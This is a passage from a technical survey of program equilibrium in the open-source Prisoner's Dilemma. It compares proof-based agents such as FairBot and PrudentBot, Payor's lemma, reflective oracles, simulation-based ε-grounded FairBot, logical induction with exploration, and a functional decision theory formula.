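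This matters because FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only if they can prove that the other agent will cooperate. An agent that reasons well about payoffs may still lose their cooperation if its reasoning is too complex for them to find that proof. CooperateBot always cooperates without reasoning, so it is easy to predict but also easy to exploit.

### What a successful rule would have to give up

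The impossibility result depends on four assumptions, and a rule with all of PrudentBot's properties must drop at least one of them.

The most obvious assumption is that the rule refers to no third program. PrudentBot drops this assumption and succeeds, but it uses a test that has nothing to do with the agent's own payoff.

Another assumption is that the rule follows one fixed formula of provability logic. Barasz and colleagues mention a rule that does not. It cooperates with an opponent if some formal system proves both that the opponent is unexploitable and that the opponent cooperates. This rule does not require choosing a particular program as a test. CooperateBot is exploitable, so it would not meet the rule's conditions. But whether an opponent is unexploitable depends on how it plays against every possible program, so the rule refers to far more third-party matches than PrudentBot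 does. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a manageable way to study such agents.

The theorem also assumes that the agent learns about the match only through provability and uses PA's material conditional to link actions to payoffs. Limiting proof length already relaxes the first assumption, because the agent can then treat two theorems differently when one is harder to prove. An agent could instead assign probabilities to its opponent's moves, or use another conditional. A new conditional would have to keep "if I defect, I get 3" true against CooperateBot and false against FairBot, even when the agent can prove that it won't defect.

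Finally, modal UDT chooses a single action in a single match. FairBot's response depends on what PA can prove about the agent, so the agent's payoff depends on how it chooses as well as on which action it chooses. An agent that evaluated whole policies or programs could take this into account by comparing a program that provably cooperates with FairBot, which yields 2, with GreedyBot, which yields 1.

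## Can a different conditional replace the test against a third program?

MirrorBot's check on its opponent failed because, once MirrorBot had proved that it would cooperate, every sentence beginning "if I defect" was true. One way to repair this is to replace a → b with □a → b, where a again means that the agent cooperates and b means that its opponent does. The new conditional means "if PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It comes from work on a short theorem by James Payor.

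### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) presents the theorem that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the lemma's condition by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The condition is that everyone cooperates if the group can verify that it is trustworthy.

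The proof takes five steps.

1. PA proves x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. Putting boxes around both sides, PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By the lemma's condition, □(□x → x) gives x. So PA proves □x → x.
4. PA can check that proof, so it proves □(□x → x).
5. By the lemma's condition again, PA proves x.

Löb's theorem would give x immediately after step 3. Payor's proof doesn't use the theorem, so it needs neither the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem nor the rule □p → □□p. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic this way, compared with about 18 for an argument that proves Löb's theorem first.

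Payor's lemma adds no new theorems to PA. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Abram Demski points out that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, by Löb's theorem. The lemma's condition is therefore equivalent to that of Löb's theorem. The two conditions differ only if the box means something other than provability.

### A cooperative program built on the lemma

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* turns this idea into a program for two players.

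```
PayorFairBot(X):
    search PA for a proof of "if PA proves that I cooperate, X cooperates"
    if there is one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

As a formula, this is a ↔ □(□a → b). Suppose the opponent is a separately written program of the same kind, so b ↔ □(□b → a).

1. PA proves a → (□b → a), which is true whatever a and b are.
2. Putting boxes around both sides, PA proves □a → □(□b → a).
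3. The opponent cooperates exactly when □(□b → a) is true. So PA proves □a → b.
4. The first program finds this proof and cooperates. By the same argument with the letters swapped, so does the second.

The post's author likes this argument because it resembles how people think about each other. The agent imagines its opponent on the supposition that the agent provably cooperates. The imagined opponent then imagines the agent, which cooperates by that supposition, so there is no regress. The argument involves two possible worlds beyond the real one. *How to read tableaux*, by the same author, proves that the original FairBot cooperates with itself, but that proof goes four worlds deep.

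A comment on Critch's post describes the same step as a choice. Alice is predicting Bob and sees that his decision depends on what he concludes about her. She could go on to think about Bob thinking about Alice thinking about Bob, but she should instead notice that she controls his conclusion about her and ask what he does if he concludes that she cooperates.

The supposition also has a technical advantage. An agent could prove a → b simply by proving that it will defect, but PA can't prove □a → b this way, because it would have to prove that PA has no proof of a.

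The post's author worries that supposing a proof of the agent's cooperation amounts to asking how the opponent would play against CooperateBot, which would bring back a third program. A commenter replies that the imagined opponent still has the agent's full code, together with a proof that the agent cooperates in this particular match. That proof doesn't help the opponent work out how the agent plays against DefectBot.

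### The program is FairBot

Although its formula looks different, PayorFairBot makes the same moves as FairBot. A comment on Critch's post gives the proof.

1. Suppose a is true. Then □(□a → b) is true, because the two are equivalent.
2. PA can check the proof that the program found, so □a is true, and by the same reasoning so is □□a.
3. From □(□a → b) and □□a it follows that □b.
4. Conversely, if PA proves b, it also proves the weaker sentence □a → b, so a is true.

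It follows that a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's formula. Like FairBot, the program is therefore unexploitable but cooperates with CooperateBot. *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, published in July 2026, is the same author's follow-up to the post on Payorian cooperation.

*Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself must be FairBot. A commenter finds that it must be if its formula has no box inside another box. Such an unexploitable agent can cooperate only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates (□b), which leaves four possible formulas: ⊥, □⊥, □b ∧ ¬□⊥ and □b. Of these, only □b, which is FairBot's formula, cooperates with itself.

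Nested boxes allow other agents, such as a ↔ □□b. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent, because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot.

### A PrudentBot that mentions only this match

The author of the post on Payorian cooperation suggested in the comments that an agent could also suppose a proof of its own defection:

a ↔ □((□a → b) ∧ (□¬a → ¬b))

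We can call □a → b the cooperation test and □¬a → ¬b the defection test. The agent cooperates if PA proves both, a condition that doesn't refer to a third program. The two proofs are meant to show that the opponent will do whatever the agent provably does.

The method of levels shows that this agent defects against everyone. At level 0, □a and □¬a are both true, so the cooperation test requires the opponent to cooperate at level 0 and the defection test requires it to defect there. No opponent can do both, so the agent defects at every level from level 1 up.

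The author had found part of the problem by working out the match against FairBot, and said that it "seems fatal". If PA proves that the agent defects, FairBot should defect, but only if PA does not also prove that the agent cooperates. To rule out that second proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency. The original PrudentBot runs its test against DefectBot in PA+1 for a similar reason.

The obvious repair is to run the defection test in PA+1:

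a ↔ □(□a → b) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → (□¬a → ¬b))

This agent cooperates at level 0 against any opponent, because both boxes are true at that level. So □¬a is false at every level from 1 upwards, and the defection test is true there whatever the opponent does. The PA+1 search excludes level 0, so it always succeeds. Only the cooperation test can then affect the agent's action, so the agent is again FairBot.

As with MirrorBot, the problem is a false premise, because PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of the agent's defection. Supposing that an action is provable protects against false premises only if the agent reasons in PA, but the defection test has to run in PA+1 for FairBot to pass it.

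### SharkBot

The reader who called PrudentBot's use of DefectBot "a little hacked" proposed a different agent, SharkBot. Its formula uses ◇p, which is short for ¬□¬p and means that PA does not refute p. ◇p is true at a level when p is true at some lower level.

a ↔ □(□a → b) ∧ ◇(b → ◇a)

The second part is equivalent to ◇(□¬a → ¬b), which contains the defection test. The earlier proposal cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent defects if the agent provably defects. SharkBot requires only that PA can't refute this implication, so it defects if PA proves both that the agent provably defects and that the opponent cooperates.

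Another commenter prefers SharkBot because it can cooperate with opponents too complicated for it to finish analysing in time. If it has passed the cooperation test but has no proof that it could get away with defecting, it cooperates. An agent that requires a proof of the defection test would defect instead. A simple program of that kind would defect against any opponent too clever for it to analyse, and both would do worse.

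SharkBot's proposer was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. It does defect against CooperateBot. Here is SharkBot's match with FairBot, for which b ↔ □a.

| Level | □(□a → b) | ◇(b → ◇a) | SharkBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | true | false | defects | defects |
| 2 | true | true | cooperates | defects |
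| 3 | true | true | cooperates | defects |

Nothing changes after level 2. SharkBot cooperates with FairBot, as its proposer expected, but FairBot defects, so SharkBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 3.

The ◇ causes this. No sentence beginning with ◇ is true at level 0, so SharkBot always defects there. PA therefore can never prove that SharkBot cooperates, and FairBot never finds the proof it needs. SharkBot still passes its own cooperation test, because "if PA proves that I cooperate, FairBot cooperates" is true by FairBot's definition. But since PA doesn't prove that SharkBot cooperates, this conditional doesn't determine what FairBot will do.

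SharkBot also defects against its own copy. At level 0 both copies defect while □a is true, so the cooperation test is false there. The search for a proof of the test therefore fails at every level from 1 up.

The table gives each agent's payoff. "PA+1 version" is the Payor-style PrudentBot with its defection test in PA+1.

| Opponent | PayorFairBot | Payor-style PrudentBot | PA+1 version | SharkBot |
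|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PayorFairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Its own copy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No column has both a 3 against CooperateBot and a 2 against FairBot, and the theorem on rank 0 agents shows that no formula of this type can produce one.

### What an action brings about

The post on Payorian cooperation still defends the premise □a, on the grounds that an opponent in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma responds to what it can prove about the agent's action and never sees the action itself. The post extends this argument to single-player problems, where the environment contains a program that acts when it proves that an action is right, so the consequences begin with the existence of a proof.

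This describes FairBot and PrudentBot well. It is less convincing for the $5 and $10 bills, where the payoff depends on which bill the agent takes, not on whether anyone can prove it. The author also says the premise should perhaps be provability with a consistency assumption, because if PA were inconsistent, a program looking for a proof that the agent cooperates might first find a proof that it defects. But a premise about PA+1 still concerns only the two players' moves, so the theorem on rank 0 agents would still apply.

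In the same discussion, the author gave up on writing modal agents by hand and proposed splitting an agent into a "quant", which reports what would follow from each action, and a "manager", which acts on the report. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manager cooperates if the report is that the opponent will do whatever the agent does, and defects otherwise. This manager is easy to write, and its rule could be extended to other payoffs. The only unsolved part is the quant, which has to evaluate logical counterfactuals.

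### Using the length and order of proofs

A commenter in that discussion suggests a PrudentBot that compares the lengths of two proofs. Let n be the length of the shortest proof that the agent can obtain mutual cooperation, and m the length of the shortest proof that it can defect while its opponent cooperates. The agent cooperates if n exists and m is greater than f(n), where f(n) is somewhat larger than n.

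Explobot's fixed limits could misclassify a CooperateBot written in convoluted code. This agent's limit grows with the difficulty of the opponent, which should help. Any proof that CooperateBot cooperates supports both conclusions, so m is close to n. FairBot is harder to classify. If it cooperates, PA can verify that too, so there is also a proof that seems to allow exploitation, and the agent has to stop searching before it reaches that proof. The commenter had not checked whether any choice of f achieves this, and warned that the idea could easily break.

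In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, transhumanist_atom_understander, who had earlier written the post on Payorian cooperation, uses the order in which proofs appear. The post objects to the "otherwise, defect" line in modal agents because a real program must choose when to give up searching and defect. In the alternative, the program searches through all proofs for "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. If it finds neither, it never makes a move.

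*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026) defines one such program. It cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects when it finds a proof that "your defection is proved before my defection". It cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against DefectBot, but it fails to exploit CooperateBot. Formulas of ordinary provability logic can't express which of two proofs comes first, so the theorem on rank 0 agents doesn't cover programs like this. But so far the new method has reproduced only FairBot's behaviour.

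### From provable to probable

Payor's lemma may be more useful when the box stands for high probability. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski fixes a threshold between 0 and 1 and reads □x as "the probability of x is above the threshold". Two rules still hold under this reading. If the logic proves x, then x has probability 1, so □x holds. And if the logic proves that x implies y, then y is at least as probable as x, so □x implies □y. The proof of Payor's lemma uses only these two rules, so it still works.

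The proof of Löb's theorem also relies on the rule that □x and □(x → y) together give □y, even when x → y is not itself a theorem. This rule can fail if □ means having a probability above 0.9, since x and x → y could each have probability 0.92 while y had only 0.84. Demski's later post gives a more intuitive reason to expect the theorem not to carry over to probabilities. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if x is provable, then x" only when it can prove x, but a person can reasonably think "my opinion about x is probably accurate" while thinking x unlikely.

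He also hopes that probabilities would make cooperation less fragile. Whether an agent cooperates can depend on whether it reasons in PA or PA+1, although anyone confident that both are sound should hardly care which one the agent uses.

The proof that two PayorFairBots cooperate also uses only the two surviving rules, so it works for probabilities too, provided that each program's definition is a theorem of the logic. The proof that PayorFairBot is FairBot does not carry over, and neither does its guarantee of safety. Against DefectBot, the program's condition becomes "it is probable that I don't consider my cooperation probable". PA can't prove the corresponding sentence about provability, but the two rules allow a system of probabilities to give this one a high probability. The program would then cooperate with DefectBot and get 0.

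The AI Alignment Forum's page on *Payor's Lemma* also lists Yudhister Kumar's post *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. In May 2026, LessWrong's wiki entry on the lemma still described cooperation under uncertainty as something the lemma would make possible "if it works out".

Even a sound probabilistic lemma would not supply a general decision procedure. Demski notes that Critch's strategy, which is to cooperate if a shared belief in cooperation would make everyone cooperate, is a fixed strategy for a known game, so someone has to specify in advance which action counts as cooperation. Proof-based decision theory provides the matching general procedure for Löb's theorem. Demski tried to construct one for Payor's lemma but was not satisfied with it. He doubted that it generalised Critch's strategy, and he didn't see how to do that without giving the agent data about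 the other agents, which he thought "seems anti-naturalistic".

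## Can probabilities replace proofs?

An agent that assigns probabilities to its opponent's moves doesn't need a proof that the opponent will cooperate. It can calculate the expected payoff of each action and take the action with the highest, as ordinary decision theory recommends. The difficulty is that the opponent may be making the same calculation about the agent.

### Reflective oracles

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails, but then the first would have predicted tails and shown tails too. The same problem arises for every pair of moves, so none is consistent with perfect prediction. Giving the players a halting oracle doesn't help, because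 the oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use an oracle, and the players now use one.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can ask the oracle whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if M uses the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p, answers no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

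This last rule avoids paradox. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If M returned 1 with probability above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes, and M would always return 0. If the probability were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no, and M would always return 1. The only consistent probability is 0.5, which the oracle produces by answering yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

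Their agent has a model of the world that gives a payoff for each of its actions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To choose between action 0 and action 1, it describes a program that returns 1 with probability

(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. It is greater exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, so the agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The world model may contain other agents that choose in the same way. It needs no list of players, because an opponent is part of the world just as a rock is.

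When several such agents play a game, their moves form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let action 1 be defecting, and divide the payoffs by 3 to fit the scale. Defecting always gives one point more than cooperating, or 1/3 after scaling, so the probability in the question is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The oracle must answer yes, so the agent defects. Its opponent does the same, and each gets 1 point on the original scale.

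This rule refers only to the agent's own actions and their payoffs, and it works in any finite game. But it is a version of causal decision theory, so it treats even the move of an exact copy as fixed. Fallenstein and colleagues also treat separate calls to the oracle as independent, even when the query is the same. Two identical agents that are indifferent between their actions may therefore make different moves, although the argument for cooperating with a copy requires that copies always make the same move.

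### Learning what the other players will do

These agents start with a model that includes their opponents' programs. If they have to learn how their opponents play, they face the grain-of-truth problem. A player who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule can learn an opponent's strategy only if the player's initial beliefs gave that strategy some probability. But the opponent's best strategy depends on the opponent's own beliefs, and the player may not have considered it. If the player adds it, the player's own best strategy changes, and the opponent may not have considered the new one.

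Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993, gave a small example in which the lists are compatible. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind. But this list is very short, and it works for only one known game.

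*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a much larger class, made up of every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. It contains all computable strategies and the best replies to any reasonable beliefs about the class. Players with such beliefs who repeatedly play a known game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. A similar result holds for players who don't know the game, if each repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its probability and acts as if it were true. An ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, though it can't compute how close it is.

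Repeating the game can support cooperation because each player can punish the other in later rounds. A single Prisoner's Dilemma has no later rounds, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. The players in this construction also believe that the others choose their strategies independently, so they do not treat their own choice as evidence about what a similar player will choose.

### Cooperating slightly more than the opponent

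NicerBot restores cooperation by asking the oracle how likely its opponent is to cooperate, then cooperating with slightly higher probability. In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Garrabrant objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, does not look like the product of a general decision theory, and has no obvious extension to something like PrudentBot. Whether the first objection holds depends on how NicerBot raises the probability.

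Let x be the probability that a player cooperates and y the probability that its opponent does. The player's expected payoff is 1 + 2y − x, because the opponent's cooperation adds two points to the player's payoff and the player's own cooperation subtracts one.

The opponent that got 2 + ε from NicerBot could do so because NicerBot simply added ε to x.

Suppose instead that NicerBot cooperates unconditionally with probability ε and otherwise matches its opponent's probability of cooperating. Then y = ε + (1 − ε)x, and the opponent's payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x. If ε is less than 1/2, this payoff increases with x and reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 1. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, so two programs of this kind form a Nash equilibrium.

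### Running the opponent instead of asking an oracle

The second version of the rule also works without an oracle if the program runs its opponent and copies the result. This program is called the ε-grounded FairBot, and Oesterheld introduced it in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It is the simulating program that PrudentBot failed to cooperate with.

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε, cooperate
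    otherwise, run X against GroundedFairBot and copy its move
```

When this program plays a copy of itself, each run either cooperates outright or starts another run. With probability 1, the chain eventually reaches a run that cooperates outright, and every run above it copies that move. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 2. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 if ε is 0.05.

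Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε and gets 0, and otherwise copies DefectBot's defection and gets 1. Its expected payoff is 1 − ε, or 0.95 in this example, while DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε, or 1.10. DefectBot can exploit the program slightly, but it can't exploit FairBot. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the program slower. With ε at 0.01, the program gets 0.99 against DefectBot, but a match between two copies of the program takes 99 simulations on average.

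Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later round. The program is much easier to write than one that searches for proofs, and it works against opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. But its rule still refers to the opponent's move, because it tells the program to copy that move.

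*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the idea to more players. If a program simulates two opponents and each does the same, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the simulations multiply faster than they stop. In the new version, all the programs receive the same list of random numbers. A program moves immediately if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it simulates every player, including itself, with numbers removed from the front of the list. All the simulations stop at the same number in the list, however many simulations are running. The programs are in effect playing a repeated game in simulation, so a programmer can make them follow any computable strategy for that game.

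The drawback of this flexibility is that the programmer has to choose which bargain the simulations will enforce. With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than it could secure if all the others punished it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperated only 60% of the time. They would get 1.2 and 2.4, and each would accept this because the alternative was mutual defection.

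### The opponent that cooperates anyway

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have got 3. Oesterheld discussed this with Filan in February 2026, in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. He agreed that there is no reason to cooperate with a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but was less sure about a CooperateBot submitted by someone who knows the literature.

Someone might choose an opponent at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Suppose the chance of getting CooperateBot is 1/4. A program that always defects gets 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from each of the others, for an average of 1.5. A program that always cooperates always gets 2. An agent facing CooperateBot may therefore have good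 reason to cooperate, because another program in the series may be simulating that match.

Oesterheld would still like a program that exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with itself. He and Filan share the earlier complaint about PrudentBot's test against DefectBot, and would rather test whether the opponent still cooperates if the program itself defects. But neither knows how to run that test by simulation, because simulating an opponent that faces "this program, except that it defects" requires specifying the altered program. Filan suggests finding where the opponent's code stores the predicted move and changing it there, but he doubts this is the right approach even where it is possible. Oesterheld notes that the question becomes clearer if players can run each other's programs but not read them, since one could then replace the result of each run with a chosen move.

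### Predictions about predictions

Garrabrant's construction gives a player something close to this test without altering any program. Each player receives a prediction written as a string of Cs ("cooperate") and Ds ("defect"). The first letter is the opponent's move, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player's move, the third is what the opponent expects the player to have predicted, and so on. A string beginning CD means that the opponent cooperates even though it expects the player to defect.

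To decide a match, the construction builds up the predictions from nothing:

1. Choose one player at random and give it an empty prediction. Write down its move.
2. Give the other player that letter as its prediction, and write down its move.
3. Keep alternating. Each player's prediction is the list of moves so far, with the most recent first.
4. The long-run frequency of each player's moves is the probability that it cooperates.

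ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if its prediction is empty and otherwise plays the first letter of the prediction. Two copies produce CCCC… and cooperate. If the program instead defected on an empty prediction, two copies would produce DDDD…, which is just as consistent. Their cooperation therefore depends on the programmer's choice for a case that has probability 0 in the finished match.

There is also a counterpart of PrudentBot:

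```
ProbabilisticPrudentBot(prediction):
    if it has 0 or 1 letters, defect
    if it has 2 or 3 letters, cooperate
    if it starts with CDC, defect
    if it is exactly CCCD or CCCDC, defect
    otherwise, make the move given by the first letter
```

Here is its match with CooperateBot when ProbabilisticPrudentBot goes first.

| Step | Player | Prediction | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | empty | D |
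| 2 | CooperateBot | D | C |
| 3 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CD | C |
| 4 | CooperateBot | CCD | C |
| 5 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CCCD | D |
| 6 | CooperateBot | DCCCD | C |
| 7 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CDCCCD | D |
| 8 | CooperateBot | DCDCCCD | C |

From step 7 on, every prediction that ProbabilisticPrudentBot receives starts with CDC, so it always defects and gets 3. Against ProbabilisticFairBot, the moves are DDCCCC…, because ProbabilisticFairBot responds to a predicted defection by defecting. Both then cooperate permanently, as do two copies of ProbabilisticPrudentBot. ProbabilisticPrudentBot is unexploitable because, when predictions are long, it cooperates only if their first letter is C.

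ProbabilisticPrudentBot thus has counterparts of all four of PrudentBot's properties, and it never checks how its opponent would play against a third program. The theorem on rank 0 agents does not rule this out, because the program responds to sampled predictions rather than to what is provable. But its rule still refers to the opponent's move, and the programmer tuned that rule by hand. Without the line about CCCD and CCCDC, it would cooperate from step 5 onward and get only 2 against CooperateBot.

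Garrabrant calls the post "very hand-waivey", and a commenter raises a serious objection. Real agents have no oracle to supply the predictions, so they would have to calculate the long-run behaviour themselves. An opponent could behave like ProbabilisticFairBot whenever its prediction was finite and defect when that prediction was infinite. To guard against this, each player would need a proof that the other follows the scheme. Two players could get such proofs by an argument like the one for two FairBots, but then they might as well use that argument to cooperate directly.

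The commenter also shows that no general method can calculate the results. A program could cooperate exactly when some other computation stops in fewer steps than the program's prediction has letters. If the computation ever stops, the program cooperates whenever the prediction is long enough, and otherwise it never cooperates. A general method for working out such programs' long-run behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem. The commenter expects the calculation to be possible if each player has a provable limit on how many letters it reads.

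### Conditioning on one's own action

All of these cooperative programs are still open to the complaint that they do not come from a general decision theory. A more general rule uses logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, including claims about what a given program will output.

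The inductor works like a betting market. The price of a claim, between 0 and 1, is its probability, and a bet on the claim pays 1 if it proves true. The traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. So if a simple pattern would let a trader keep winning, the prices must eventually reflect it.

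An agent can use these probabilities to decide. For each action a and payoff u, it divides the probability of "I take a and get u" by the probability of "I take a", which gives the probability of getting u if it takes a. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The rule refers only to the agent's own actions and payoffs. Against a copy, the inductor should learn that both players always make the same move, which would make cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1.

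The trouble comes from the division. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, the rule divides by zero. If the probability is merely tiny, a tiny error can change the answer completely. Suppose the agent has nearly always defected against its copy, and its inductor gives these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| I cooperate and my copy cooperates | 0.0001 |
| I cooperate and my copy defects | 0.0009 |
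| I defect and my copy defects | 0.999 |

The second claim is impossible, but the inductor's probability for it is off by less than a thousandth. Yet the probability that the copy defects, given that the agent cooperates, is 0.0009/0.001, or 90%. Cooperating therefore seems worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and defecting 1, so the agent defects again and never learns what cooperating would have earned.

The market doesn't have to correct this. A trader who knows that copies always make the same move can bet against the impossible claim, but wins only 0.0009. If the price then halves in each new game, the trader's total winnings stay below 0.0018 no matter how many games the agent plays. The inductor only has to prevent unlimited profits, so the impossible claim's probability can shrink to zero while the 90% stays the same.

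An action that the agent almost never takes can have almost any expected payoff. This resembles the failure that spurious proofs caused in the 5-and-10 problem, where an action that the agent would not take could have any payoff.

### What exploration teaches

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action regardless of its expected payoff. This keeps every action's probability from becoming too small and gives the inductor evidence about all of them. One danger is that the environment may punish exploration itself, as in Troll Bridge. Another arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma and depends on where the random numbers come from.

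Suppose two agents with the same rule play a long series of separate games. They normally cooperate, but each explores by defecting in 1% of games. If they explore in the same games, they always make the same move, so they learn that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2, and they continue to cooperate.

If each agent explores at its own random times, its opponent cooperates 99% of the time whatever the agent does. Defecting then yields 1 + 2 × 0.99 = 2.98 on average, and cooperating yields 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. Both agents learn that defecting yields one point more, and both end up defecting. Their probabilities are accurate, but they describe what happens when an agent departs from its usual choice at random, not what would happen if the rule that both agents follow led to a different choice.

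The same thing happens against the ε-grounded FairBot. The best response is to always cooperate, which yields 2. But if the simulated agent explores at different times from the real one, the opponent's move doesn't depend on whether the real agent is exploring, so each exploratory defection seems to gain a point. An agent that learns from this ends up defecting nearly all the time and gets only a little more than 1.

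Cooper and colleagues find that separate sources of randomness also limit simulation-based programs, which can no longer sustain every outcome that they could with shared randomness. If each player simulates the others with its own random numbers, a player can defect with a small probability, and the others may not detect this at the same time, so they can't coordinate a punishment.

### Agents that predict themselves

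An agent could also start with the belief that similar agents choose alike, instead of learning it from exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents. Each agent assigns probabilities to whole "universes" that include itself, its surroundings and any other agents. It therefore predicts its own actions along with everything else, and its action can be evidence about what another agent will do.

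The agent gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. The agent therefore expects some similarity before it has seen anyone play. This also removes the need for shared source code, since an agent can infer from behaviour or a common origin that another agent is like itself.

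In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, such an agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. Wyeth and colleagues study players that also learn by Bayes' rule and model one another, but these players assume that their choices are independent, so both defect in a single game. The two theories have equally general rules for choosing an action, but differ in what the agents believe about how their choices are connected.

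Meulemans and colleagues also need their agents to give some probability to the universe they are actually in, which is another grain-of-truth problem. They solve it by replacing reflective oracles with a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it.

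The convergence theorem guarantees accurate predictions about what actually happens, but not about what would follow from actions that an agent never takes. For example, two agents that always defect could each believe that the other would respond to cooperation with defection, and neither would ever see evidence against that belief. The theory also defines the probability of an outcome given an action by dividing by the action's probability, so it is undefined when the action has probability 0.

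Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory and defend it as the rational choice for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. This explains how their agents can cooperate even though their decision rule doesn't mention the opponent. But it also means their agents may pay the $1,000 in the termite example, where an LDT agent would keep the money.

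## Can the agent choose a policy instead of an action?

FairBot and PrudentBot respond to what they can prove about an agent's whole decision algorithm. Functional decision theory allows for this by scoring the output of that algorithm. Arbital gives the theory as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Q(s) = [the policy π in Π with the highest Σᵢ U(oᵢ) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ oᵢ)](s)

- Q is the agent's decision algorithm.
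- s is what the agent observes. In the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the opponent's source code.
- Π is the set of available policies, and π is one of them. In this game, a policy lists a move for every possible opponent.
- o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and U(oᵢ) is what outcome oᵢ is worth to the agent.
- ⌜Q = π⌝ is the statement that Q outputs π.
- ▷ stands for a logical counterfactual, so P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ oᵢ) is the probability that oᵢ would happen if Q output π.

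The sum is the expected payoff of a policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected payoff, then makes the move that this policy assigns to s.

### What the formula recommends

Suppose someone gives the agent correct values for every logical counterfactual. The table shows what each move would then be worth against five opponents.

| Opponent | If the algorithm cooperates | If the algorithm defects | Choice |
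|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | defect |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 | defect |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | cooperate |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 1 | cooperate |
| Its own copy | 2 | 1 | cooperate |

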